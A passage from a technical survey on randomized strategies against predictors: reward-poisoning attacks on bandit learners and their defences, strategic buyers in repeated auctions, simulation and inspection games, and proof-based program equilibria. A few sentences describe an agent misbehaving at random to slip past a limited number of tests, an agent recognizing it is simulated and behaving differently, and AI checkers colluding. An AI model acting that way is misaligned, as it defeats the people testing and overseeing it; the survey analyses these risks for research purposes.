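where D adds up how much more each better action pays than the target, K is the number of actions and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Raising the target's rewards instead would be far more expensive, since the attacker would have to pay in nearly every round.

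Jun and colleagues also attack an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner, which explores without random draws. It adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner takes the action more often and grows slowly with time. If the attacker pushes an action's average far below the target's, the bonus takes a very long time to grow enough to close the gap. With two actions, noise of 0.1 and a margin of 1, their theorem implies that the learner very probably takes the better action at most three times in ten million rounds.

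In their simulations, the two actions' average rewards differed by 0.1. An ε-greedy learner with an exploration rate of 1/t took the inferior action in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without the attack. The UCB learner took it in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in only 156 without the attack. Much of the attack on UCB consisted of large changes to early rewards. Such changes would be impossible if the reward could only be a click or no click, and Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards need a separate analysis.

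Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, aim for a similar logarithmic bound on the attacker's total change to the rewards, against any learner whose regret grows only like log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change needed against UCB to the order of √(log T) and gives the first lower bound on the change such an attack requires.

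### Hiding when the learner explores

These attackers act after seeing the learner's choice. An attacker that must commit before seeing it is much weaker. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) study an attacker that knows the learner's current probabilities and past choices but not its next random draw. A policy-sampling predictor has the same information and no more. They count the largest change the attacker makes to any action's reward in each round, even if the learner takes a different action and never sees the change.

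Suppose such an attacker sets G's reward to 0 in the first 1,000 rounds of the example and then stops. In a typical run, the learner tries G about 28 times in those rounds and about 23 times in the other 99,000. G's average therefore stays below 0.5 for most or all of the run. This attacker changes G's reward in 1,000 rounds, whereas one that could see the learner's choices would need to change it in only about 28 for the same effect.

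The learner could instead explore at a constant rate of 0.1%, which gives about the same number of exploratory rounds but spreads them evenly. If it starts out favouring B, the attacker has to falsify G's reward in about 55,000 rounds to spoil 28 trials.

| How the learner explores | Its loss without an attack | Cost of attack, choice visible | Cost of attack, choice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 10/t | 25 | 28 | 1,000 |
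| In 0.1% of rounds throughout | about 1,000 | 28 | 55,000 |

The attack requires only 28 in the third column because the learner rarely tries G. It requires more in the last column because the attacker doesn't know when the learner will try it. So exploring rarely makes a learner easier to attack, but random timing can help protect it. Spreading the exploration out makes its timing harder to exploit, but the learner then takes about 2,000 rounds to discover G even if nobody attacks.

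A deterministic learner gets no such protection from an attacker that knows its program. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the attacker can falsify the best action's reward whenever the learner is about to take that action. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that knowing a deterministic learner's probabilities is equivalent to knowing its action.

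*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) compares fixed and random schedules. The learner has T tests to find the best of L options, such as vaccine designs. A standard method, Successive Halving, divides the tests into phases, tests each remaining option equally often on a fixed schedule, and drops the worse half after each phase. The paper's random version instead draws one of the remaining options uniformly at random for each test. The attacker sees every option's reward before altering any, but doesn't see which option was drawn for the current test.

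With 32 options and 2,000 tests, Successive Halving has 400 tests in its first phase and gives each option 12 of them. An attacker that knows the schedule can make the best option look poor by falsifying that option's 12 tests. If the attacker picks 12 rounds in advance against the random version, on average fewer than one of them will test the best option. To be sure of falsifying all of that option's tests, it has to falsify all 400 rounds.

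Let L be the number of options and Δ the difference in average reward between the best two. Zhong and colleagues prove that Successive Halving can fail at least half the time if the corruption per test is slightly above 2Δ/(L log₂ L) and the number of tests is large. The random version still finds the best option with probability approaching 1 as the number of tests grows if the corruption per test is below Δ/(8 log₂ L). The second threshold is L/16 times the first, so the proven advantage is only a factor of two with 32 options but a factor of 100 with 1,600. In their simulations, the random version always outperformed Successive Halving and a fixed schedule that tests all options equally when under attack. No method can reliably find the best option if the corruption per test can exceed 2Δ.

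If nobody attacks, randomizing weakens the guarantee only modestly. The bound on the random version's chance of failing is about L times higher, but it still falls exponentially with the number of tests.

### What the defences cost

Lykouris and colleagues use random timing to build a learner that doesn't need the amount of corruption specified in advance. They start with a learner that cycles through the remaining actions and drops an action once it looks clearly worse. This learner is easy to trick because it drops actions after a short initial phase and never returns to them.

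The remedy is to run a fast copy of this learner alongside a slow one. If the attacker can make changes totalling C, the slow copy is used with probability 1/C in each round. When C is 100, the slow copy chooses in about 1% of rounds and encounters at most 1 unit of corruption on average. There is a 99% chance that it encounters less than 8 units while it is still comparing actions. The fast copy also drops any action that the slow copy drops.

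If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies (about 17 for 100,000 rounds), each half as likely to choose the action as the one before. At least one copy is slow enough to encounter little corruption, and its results eventually correct the faster copies. When nobody attacks, the regret bound has an extra factor of log T. Under attack, each inferior action adds a term to the bound that is proportional to C times K/Δ, multiplied by some logarithms.

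The growth with C is partly unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues prove that if a learner's regret without corruption grows only like log T, some attacks of some size C cause it regret proportional to C. Such a learner tries inferior actions so rarely that there must be long stretches in which it tries them only a few times. Before one of these stretches, the attacker falsifies the rewards so that the best action looks inferior, and the learner then tries that action too rarely to notice the mistake.

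*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improves the guarantee so that the corruption adds about KC to the regret, without the division by Δ. Its method also depends on random draws that the attacker can't see.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) shows that the best possible regret bound can depend on √C instead of C. This tight result covers learners that see what every action would have earned. The square root can apply only if regret is measured using the falsified rewards. Lykouris and colleagues note that if it is measured using the true rewards, an attacker can make a good action and a bad one look identical for C rounds, and any learner may then lose about C/2.

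Many practical learners also use information about each situation, such as a reader's interests. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) proves that such a learner's total loss over T rounds grows at most like √(TC) if the attacker corrupts C rounds that it picked before the learner acted. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero if the share of corrupted rounds does.

### When the attacker sees the choice first

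*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that it is more realistic to assume the attacker acts after seeing the learner's choice. A malicious user of a recommendation system, for example, sees the recommendation before giving false feedback. Hiding the random draw doesn't help the learner against such an attacker, who sees the resulting choice before having to corrupt any rewards.

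Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, compare attackers that see the learner's choice before acting with attackers that don't. If the learner has K actions and knows the attacker's budget C, seeing the choice first raises the unavoidable extra regret from about C to about KC. An attacker that sees the choice needs to use its budget only when the learner takes the action it wants to discredit, which happens in one round in K if the learner takes the actions in turn.

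An attacker also needs a smaller budget against a learner that performs well when it isn't attacked. Adapting earlier results, Wang and colleagues state that if a learner's regret without an attack is R, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make the learner lose a fixed share of the reward in every round. In the example with actions G and B, the learner would normally lose 25 by exploring, and an attack that used a budget of 31 made it lose 50,000.

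A learner that doesn't know C can protect itself better only by accepting more regret when nobody attacks. If its regret is at most on the order of T^α + C^β, then β must be at least 1/α. The second term must therefore grow at least as fast as C² when the first is the usual √T, and at least as fast as C^(4/3) when the first is T^(3/4). Wang and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most about √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

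When C is known, their defence uses no randomness. The learner takes the remaining actions in turn. After N trials of an action, corruption totalling C can have moved its average by at most C/N, so the learner adds C/N to its usual margin of error before dropping an action. Suppose the attacker in the example has a budget of 31, and ignore the margin for noise, since the true rewards are constant. The learner keeps testing both actions until the attacker has spent its budget and the true results bring G's average back up. It drops B after about 187 trials of each, having lost about 93 instead of 50,000. If nobody attacks, it still needs about 125 trials of each before it can drop B, and loses about 62 instead of 25.

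A learner that never has to explore on purpose may be the safest. In some problems, situations vary enough that a learner gets evidence about every action just by taking the one that looks best each time. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that in these problems a greedy learner performs close to the best possible under attack, even without knowing the attacker's budget C. This learner has no small set of exploratory rounds for the attacker to target.

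In linear bandits, where d numbers describe each action and the average reward is a weighted sum of them, the best achievable regret is about d√T + dC. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) traces how successive methods reached this bound. Most of these methods assume that extreme rewards are rare. The problem is harder if the uncorrupted rewards can also change over time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies this case with an attacker that sees the learner's choice. Its method nearly removes an extra factor of √d from the first term of the previous bound.

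### A buyer who refuses good prices

A buyer can mislead a learner without falsifying anything. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) consider a seller who offers the same buyer one item, such as advertising space on a web page, in each of T rounds. She names a price and he accepts or refuses. She doesn't know what the item is worth to him, so she experiments with prices. He knows the program she uses to choose them.

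Suppose each item is worth 80 cents to a buyer. If he accepts every price up to 80 cents, an ordinary learning algorithm soon charges him nearly that much. If he refuses every price above 10 cents, the algorithm learns that higher prices bring in nothing and charges him 10 cents. He gives up some good deals early on and then gains 70 cents a round.

The seller's external regret is close to zero, because 10 cents was the best price given his refusals. Her policy regret is also close to zero, because he follows the same rule whatever she has charged before. Amin and colleagues therefore compare her revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, one who accepts any price up to the item's value. They call the shortfall strategic regret.

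How much the buyer can gain depends on his patience. Suppose each round counts γ times as much to him as the one before, while the seller counts all rounds equally. The buyer's horizon is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … over all T rounds, which is about 10 if γ is 0.9 and about 100 if γ is 0.99. An advertiser may be impatient because he wants to reach people who have just visited his website.

One pricing algorithm starts at $1 and lowers the price slightly after each refusal. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal multiplies the price by 100/101. A buyer who refuses loses today's purchase and makes later ones only about 1% cheaper. If his horizon is 10, he starts accepting by the time the price falls to about 72 cents, and the seller loses at most about a tenth of the $8,000 she could have earned. If his horizon is 100, he may hold out until the price is about 40 cents. In general, her regret over T rounds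 is at most on the order of the horizon times √T. She makes no random draws and announces her rule in advance, so her protection comes from how little each refusal changes the price.

That algorithm is for a buyer whose value never changes. If his value varies at random, the seller can use a second algorithm, which works in phases that double in length. In each phase, she tests every price on a list for a number of rounds, in a known order. For the rest of the phase, she charges the price that earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie once testing ends, because the next phase starts afresh. But during testing, he may refuse good prices to get a lower one later.

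The buyer gains less from lying when the seller tests each price for longer. Suppose he again values every item at 80 cents and has a γ of 0.99, and she tests 40 cents and then 70 cents for equally many rounds. To make 40 cents look better, he must refuse just over three-sevenths of the offers at 70 cents, and he does best to refuse the last ones. Each refusal costs him 10 cents, and each later round at the lower price gains him 30 cents. If the phase after testing is long, he gains from lying only when it takes no more than about 138 refusals, so he has no reason to lie if she tests 70 cents for more than about 320 rounds. Longer tests also make her estimates more accurate.

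Ignoring logarithms, this algorithm's regret is at most about T^α + H^(1/α), where H is the buyer's horizon and the seller chooses α between 0 and 1. When H is T^(1/4), the best choice of α gives a bound of √T, compared with T^(3/4) for the first algorithm. No seller can guarantee regret below H/12. A fully patient buyer has a horizon of T, so the seller may lose a fixed share of her revenue to him in every round, whatever algorithm she uses.

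Randomizing doesn't get around this limit. If a seller draws every price uniformly at random, the buyer will answer honestly because his answers don't affect later prices, and she can learn what he would pay. But once her prices depend on his answers, a fully patient buyer has a reason to answer dishonestly, and she can't profit from what she learns.

### Taking away the reason to lie

Later work tries to weaken the effect of a buyer's bids on his future prices. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) studies auctions with several bidders, in which the highest bidder wins if his bid meets a minimum price the seller has set for him. The seller updates these prices only at the start of each episode, and each episode is twice as long as the last. A bid therefore has no effect on prices until the next episode. To a buyer with a γ of 0.99, a saving 500 rounds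 away is worth less than 1% of the same saving today.

The seller also ignores the size of the bids and learns only from who won. A bidder who lowers his bid but still wins gains nothing from it in later auctions. To influence what she learns, he has to lose an auction he wanted to win or win one at a price he didn't want to pay.

One policy in the paper picks its exploratory rounds at random within each episode, while another puts them all at the beginning. Both policies share the delay and the use of outcomes, which Golrezaei and colleagues credit for the resistance to lying. Random timing seems less important here than against an attacker with a fixed budget, because the buyer gives up something he wants each time he lies.

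Randomness has a clearer purpose in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2019). In some rounds, the seller randomly chooses one buyer to take part alone, which lets her limit how often buyers bid far from their true values.

Delay doesn't help against fully patient buyers. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* describes a scheme by Kanoria and Nazerzadeh that instead sets each buyer's minimum price using only the other buyers' bids, so a buyer can't lower his own price by underbidding. The seller still loses a fixed share of the best revenue possible with known demand, but she can make that share as small as she likes. The scheme requires all buyers' values to come from the same distribution, so that one buyer's bids are a guide to another's.

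Mahdian and colleagues use differential privacy, which typically adds random noise so that no single person's data changes the result much. A buyer with negligible influence on the price has almost no reason to lie. These two methods need several buyers, but Amin and colleagues began with the many advert auctions that attract only one bidder.

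## Proofs about hidden coins: what a simulator can and cannot learn

Several of the defences rely on random draws that the attacker can't see. Those draws are harder to keep private if the learner is a program and the attacker has a copy of it. How much harder depends on where the program gets its random numbers.

### Three sources of random numbers

Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern. If the seed is in the code, anyone with the code and enough computing time can run it and see what the agent will do.

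A predictor with less time may still be unable to foresee the action. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise for logical inductors. Take the claims "the agent explores in round 1", "the agent explores in round 2" and so on, and let tᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. To look for a pattern, give each round a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. The claims are pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a particular inductor, if

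(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

approaches p for every choice of weights that an efficient program can calculate from the round number and the inductor's prices. An agent that explores in every tenth round fails this test, because putting all the weight on those rounds gives 1 instead of 0.1.

If the claims pass the test, the inductor's probability for the nth claim on day n approaches p. If its price for "the agent explores" repeatedly rose well above p, a trader could profit by selling shares at those times. The inductor therefore learns how often the agent explores but not when, as it did in Garrabrant's game with the $100 bonus. But it assigns 10% to a distant digit of π being a 7 only until it has had time to compute the digit, and then the probability goes to 0 or 1.

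So this kind of privacy is temporary. The agent also has to compute the digit before acting on it, so it can hide its action only from predictors with less computing time than it has.

A second option is to keep the seed out of the code. Someone who has the program but not the seed can learn only the probabilities, unless they can work out the seed. If there are only a million possible seeds, a predictor that has watched 30 fair coin flips can try them all, and probably only the right one will reproduce those flips. A much longer seed makes this search impractical. But the seed exists before the prediction, so anyone who copies the agent's memory along with its code gets the seed too.

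A simulator cannot copy physical noise that arises after the prediction. The quantum coin proposed for beating Newcomb's predictor relies on such noise. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a sequence of genuinely random tosses is pseudorandom with probability 1, and extra computing time doesn't help anyone predict it.

| Source of randomness | Who can foresee the action | Who learns only the probabilities |
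|---|---|---|
| Generator with its seed in the code | Anyone with the code and time to run it | Anyone with the code but too little time |
| Generator with a secret seed | Anyone who copies or works out the seed | Anyone else with the code |
| Physical noise after the prediction | Only someone who can foresee the noise | Anyone with the code |

A predictor that runs a copy of the agent with a different seed or fresh noise is therefore a policy-sampling predictor.

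### Hiding the draw does not hide the odds

Hiding the draw doesn't help an agent against a predictor that punishes randomizing, because the predictor can find a second possible action in the agent's code regardless of the source of the random numbers. Making ε itself a secret random number doesn't help either, because the second action still has a positive probability.

The agent may do better if it reveals the draw. If it uses physical noise to take both of Newcomb's boxes with a 1% chance, it expects only $10 from this predictor. If it uses a pseudorandom generator and publishes the seed, a predictor that runs the program finds one definite action in each round. The predictor could reasonably treat the agent as deterministic and fill box 2 whenever the agent is about to take only that box. The agent then expects $990,010, the same as from a predictor that foresees its action.

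Its experiments are also more informative, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 each time and taking only box 2 pays $1,000,000. Hidden exploration, by contrast, can mislead a learner about what a habit would earn.

### Paying to learn another player's move

Unlike Newcomb's Being, which always makes a prediction, a player in a game may have to decide whether a prediction is worth giving up some payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions.

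In their main example, Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000, which will bring in a profit of $40,000. If the robot cooperates, it shares the profit equally, and if it defects, it keeps her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

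If Alice can't simulate the robot, Bob does better by having it defect whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and neither of them earns anything.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do. If she always did this, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bob would send one that defects. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both of them randomize:

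- Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time. Blind trust then loses Alice an average of 2% of $100,000, which is exactly the fee.
- Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts blindly 20% of the time. A defecting robot then earns Bob an average of 20% of $100,000, the same as a cooperative one.

Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000. The equilibrium in which she walks out still exists, but both of them prefer the new one.

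If the fee fell to $1,000, Bob would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate 80% of the time because that rate keeps Bob indifferent. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of critical prices, changing the cost of simulation changes the simulated player's equilibrium strategy but not the simulator's.

They also prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if lack of trust is the only obstacle and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Lack of trust counts as the only obstacle when letting the simulated player commit to a single action would make both players better off than in any existing equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that certain ties don't occur. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator.

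### When the simulator learns only the probabilities

In rock-paper-scissors, Alice wins every time if she learns the robot's exact move, but she gains nothing if she learns only that it plays each move a third of the time. Hiding the coin flip protects Bob here, but it prevents the deal in the loan game.

Suppose the robot cooperates with probability x and Alice can learn x for $2,000, but not how the robot's coin will land. If she trusts it, her average payoff in thousands of dollars is

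20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100.

This is positive if x is more than 5/6, or about 83.3%. If x is at least 85%, it also covers her fee. But she can't get the fee back once she has paid it, so she should trust any robot that gives her a positive average from then on.

If the robot cooperates with probability x, Bob's average payoff when Alice trusts it is 100 − 80x thousand dollars, so he wants x to be as low as she will accept. Whether she simulates or trusts blindly, he earns about $33,300 with a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, compared with $20,000 with one that always cooperates. Alice's expected payoff from trusting the 83.3% robot is zero, so if she simulated it she would lose the $2,000 that simulating costs. She therefore doesn't simulate, which leaves Bob no reason to make the robot cooperate, so she walks out.

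Bob earned $20,000 in the better equilibrium of the earlier game because his robot couldn't decide whether to defect by flipping a coin that Alice couldn't predict. He is worse off with a robot that can do this. Promising to use a better robot doesn't help, because if Alice believed him, he would gain by sending the 83.3% robot instead.

Kovařík and colleagues generalize this negative result. If the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, learning the simulated player's probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both than every equilibrium without simulation. They assume that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can respond harshly to every choice except the one it wants the simulator to make. That choice is then her best one, even if it gives her no more than she could have guaranteed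 herself without simulating, so she gains nothing that would justify paying for the simulation.

They also prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, so no simple test is likely to show when it helps. A method that always decided this quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In typical games, simulation that reveals the exact move is easier to analyse. If the payoff a player gives up to simulate is small enough, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

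### Three ways simulation can still help

Learning the probabilities can help if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can put the money somewhere safer but less profitable, and the robot can't tell. Each side then gets $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, she loses $25,000 and Bob gains the same amount.

Now Bob has to keep Alice from switching to partial trust. She prefers full trust only if

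20x − 100(1 − x) ≥ 10x − 25(1 − x),

which means that x must be at least 15/17, or about 88%. At that level, either kind of trust earns her about $5,900 before the fee, and full trust earns Bob about $29,400. In equilibrium, Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without looking. After paying for simulation, she averages about $3,400, and Bob averages about $17,200.

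For this to work, partial trust must offer a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. Here Alice can gain 40 cents for every dollar at risk, compared with 20 cents under full trust. If she could only lend half as much on the same terms, partial trust wouldn't help. Bob's payoff from cooperating under full trust must also be high enough that he doesn't prefer a less reliable robot.

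Another class of games requires both coordination and trust. Suppose there are two deals, both players must pick the same one, and each player prefers a different one. Bob usually sends a robot that picks Alice's favourite but sometimes sends one that picks his own. Alice can gain by simulating the robot because she learns which deal to pick. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can make both players better off if Bob loses enough when Alice walks out of a deal.

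The last case involves privacy. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice and Bob could each earn 100 from a joint business, and Bob would then put his profits in an account with a four-letter password. Alice wouldn't normally try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to jail. But if she could simulate Bob's exact choice, she would learn the password and steal the money, so he would refuse to start the business. If she can learn only his probabilities, he can pick the password at random and the business can go ahead. The later paper uses a similar construction to prove that learning only the probabilities sometimes helps both players when learning the exact move does not.

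### Testing a program by running it

A simulator may not be able to read a program's probabilities and may have to run the program a few times instead. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this with an agent that can behave well or badly. In one example, the simulator runs at most two tests before the real interaction, and the agent can't tell whether it is in a test or the real interaction.

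Suppose the agent gets 1 for behaving well in the real interaction, 3 for behaving badly there, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. If it behaves well with probability p and there is always exactly one test, its average payoff is

p(p + 3(1 − p)) = 3p − 2p².

The agent's average payoff is highest at p = 3/4, where it gets 1.125 instead of the 1 it would get by always behaving well. The single test is in effect a policy-sampling predictor, and the agent gains by accepting some risk of failing it.

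With two tests, the average is 3p² − 2p³, which is highest at p = 1. Adding the second test is enough here to ensure that the agent gains nothing by misbehaving at random, even though neither test reveals what it will do next. If the agent had more to gain from misbehaving, the simulator would need more tests.

### When it helps if others know your odds

In the loan game, part of Bob's problem is that Alice has to pay to learn how likely his robot is to cooperate. If she could learn this for free, he could send a robot that cooperated slightly more than 83.3% of the time. She would trust it, and he would earn about $33,300. Bob would then benefit from other people knowing his probabilities, as an inspector does.

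Take a railway that checks some of its passengers for tickets. Dodging the fare saves a passenger $10 on an unchecked trip but costs $90 on a checked one. The railway's payoffs per trip, in dollars, are:

| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Railway checks | −1 | −5 |
| Railway doesn't check | 0 | −10 |

When the two sides choose at the same time, no pair of definite choices is stable. If everyone paid, the railway would stop checking, and passengers would then stop paying. In equilibrium, the railway checks 10% of trips, which makes dodging worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 on average. Passengers dodge one trip in six, which makes checking and not checking equally costly. The railway loses about $1.67 per trip.

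*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes how each side's equilibrium probabilities in such games depend only on the other side's payoffs. If the railway found a cheaper way to check tickets, it would still check 10% of trips, but fewer passengers would dodge the fare.

Suppose the railway commits to its 10% rate in advance and shows passengers that it will keep to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) suggests using a "roulette wheel" or another device with verifiable odds. Passengers are indifferent at exactly 10%, so a rate just above that makes all of them pay. The railway's loss falls from $1.67 to about 10 cents per trip, although it checks hardly any more tickets.

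Passengers must know how often the railway checks, but not which trips it will check. If they could foresee each check, they would dodge the fare on the other 90% of trips and the railway would lose $9.10 per trip. If they couldn't verify the rate, they would suspect the railway of checking less once everyone was paying, since that would save it money.

A generator can have a secret seed and still be verified afterwards. The railway could seal the seed in an envelope in January and open it in December, so that passengers could compare the checks with the generator's output. To stop the railway from picking a seed that produces few checks, a passengers' group could add its own secret number after the envelope was sealed.

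*Recursive Inspection Games* also considers longer games with a fixed number of inspections. If the inspector can commit to its probabilities, randomizing deters the other side from violating the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once the inspections run out, the other side starts violating the rules.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a player who commits first does at least as well, comparing the ranges of possible equilibrium payoffs, as when both players choose at the same time. The result doesn't say that committing is better than waiting to see what the other side does. Leshem and Tabbach argue that commitment to an enforcement strategy is not always in the enforcer's interest.

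### Which coin should an agent want?

An agent has reason to hide its random draws if the other side gains by foreseeing them. Examples include matching pennies, Death in Damascus, passwords, ticket checks, and a learner whose exploratory rounds an attacker wants to corrupt. In these cases the agent can usually reveal its odds, and a railway that checks tickets at random gains by publishing them.

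An agent should want to be unable to make hidden draws if the other side will deal only with someone whose action it can predict. Bob is in this position in the original loan game, and so is anyone facing a predictor that punishes randomizing. Deciding against randomizing is not enough for Bob, because Alice knows he would be tempted to change his mind.

Some programs need a coin that they can all see. If two programs decide by simulating each other, each simulation contains another, and the process may never end. One solution is for each program to have a small probability of acting without simulating further. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares programs that share a list of random numbers with programs that draw their own. In one of its three-player games, the programs can all cooperate in equilibrium if they share random numbers, but not if they draw them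 privately.

### Proving that a program does not randomize

Since sampling can miss a rare action, a designer who wants to prove that an agent never randomizes has to let others read its code. The designer can publish the seed of any pseudorandom generator and remove every instruction that uses physical noise. A program that checks the clock to the nearest microsecond is also as hard to foresee as one that tosses a coin. If the agent's action depends only on information that a predictor or opponent also has, they can run the program to find out what it will do.

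The other side may also want a proof that covers situations it hasn't tried. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code and search for such proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of these programs, DupocBot, looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

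Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, so that a computer can verify these results.

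Their programs make no random draws, but DupocBot's rule implies how it would treat one that did. Suppose a program cooperates 99% of the time and defects the other 1%, using physical noise to choose. No sound proof could show that it will cooperate, so DupocBot always defects. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier for tit-for-tat, the program averages 0.01 a round against DupocBot, while another DupocBot would get 3. DupocBot therefore acts much like a predictor that punishes randomizing, although it has no rule about randomness. It would cooperate with a program that tossed a coin and ignored the result, as long as it could prove that the result made no difference.

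DupocBot defects even against a deterministic program that always cooperates if the shortest proof that it cooperates is too long. A designer who wants others to trust an agent therefore has to make it easy to analyse as well as free of hidden random draws.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. But they warn that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same information to collude. Language models can already write programs for games of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the models' programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

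A proof about the code is useful only if that code is what runs. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake code or change the program after sharing it. The agent might also recognize that it is in a simulation and behave differently. Even with the right program, a hardware fault could occasionally change the action, and a proof about the code can't rule that out. A predictor that withheld the prize over any chance that the action might change would therefore never pay a real machine. A predictor that accepted a proof about the program would have to ignore the chance of a fault.

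## Simulations, and observations of people and language models

The convergence theorems limit which policies a value-based learner can settle on, but they don't show how likely it is to settle on one in a few thousand rounds. Bell and colleagues ran simulations to find out.

### Learners that settle and learners that cycle

One simulation uses a version of Death in Damascus in which you get 5 instead of 0 if you meet Death in Aleppo. Death again draws his city from your probabilities. If you go to Aleppo with probability q, going to Damascus is worth 10q on average and going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5q. The two are equal when q is 2/3. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average payoff of about 6.67, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo.

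Bell and colleagues gave the problem to a softmax learner whose temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each for every value of α, and counted a run as a success if the learner ended up valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more. The learner succeeded reliably as long as it cooled slowly enough.

When the temperature falls quickly, small errors in the learner's estimates can change its choices a lot. The learner goes to Aleppo twice as often as to Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is higher by the temperature times ln 2. In round 5,000 that difference is about 0.05 if α is 0.3, and 0.01 if α is 0.5. A slightly larger difference makes the learner almost certain to go to one city. If it died on its early visits to Damascus, it may settle on Aleppo, where it gets 5 a round, and rarely go back to find that it would now get 10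 in Damascus.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock draws every time and so averages 0, the highest average of any policy. Choosing uniformly at random averages −3, the worst of any policy, yet it is the only strongly ratifiable policy. Always playing rock isn't ratifiable because paper would beat an opponent that always plays rock.

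Bell and colleagues ran five softmax learners and five ε-greedy learners on this game, and neither kind appeared to settle. They conjecture, but have not proved, that slow-cooling softmax learners never settle. The ε-greedy learners, with ε = 0.01, kept changing their favourite move, in ever longer cycles. Each learner averaged all its past rewards from a move, so it took more and more new results to shift the average.

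The cycling does little harm here. As long as an ε-greedy learner keeps favouring the same move, it and its opponent play different moves in only about 2% of rounds. The learner wins half of those rounds and loses the other half, so it averages about −0.09 a round. A learner that reached the ratifiable policy would average −3.

### An agent that knows the rules

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests its agent, which compares whole policies, on a version of Newcomb's problem. The small box contains $1, and the large box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy a expects one-boxing with probability (2a − 1)p + (1 − a). The predictor is a policy-sampling predictor when a = 1 and guesses at random when a = 0.5.

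The average payoff is then

10[(2a − 1)p + (1 − a)] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if a is above 0.55 and falls if a is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. With a perfect predictor it earns $10 a round, whereas an action-value learner that explored forever and settled down would earn $1. The agent's designers report that it also finds the best policy in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

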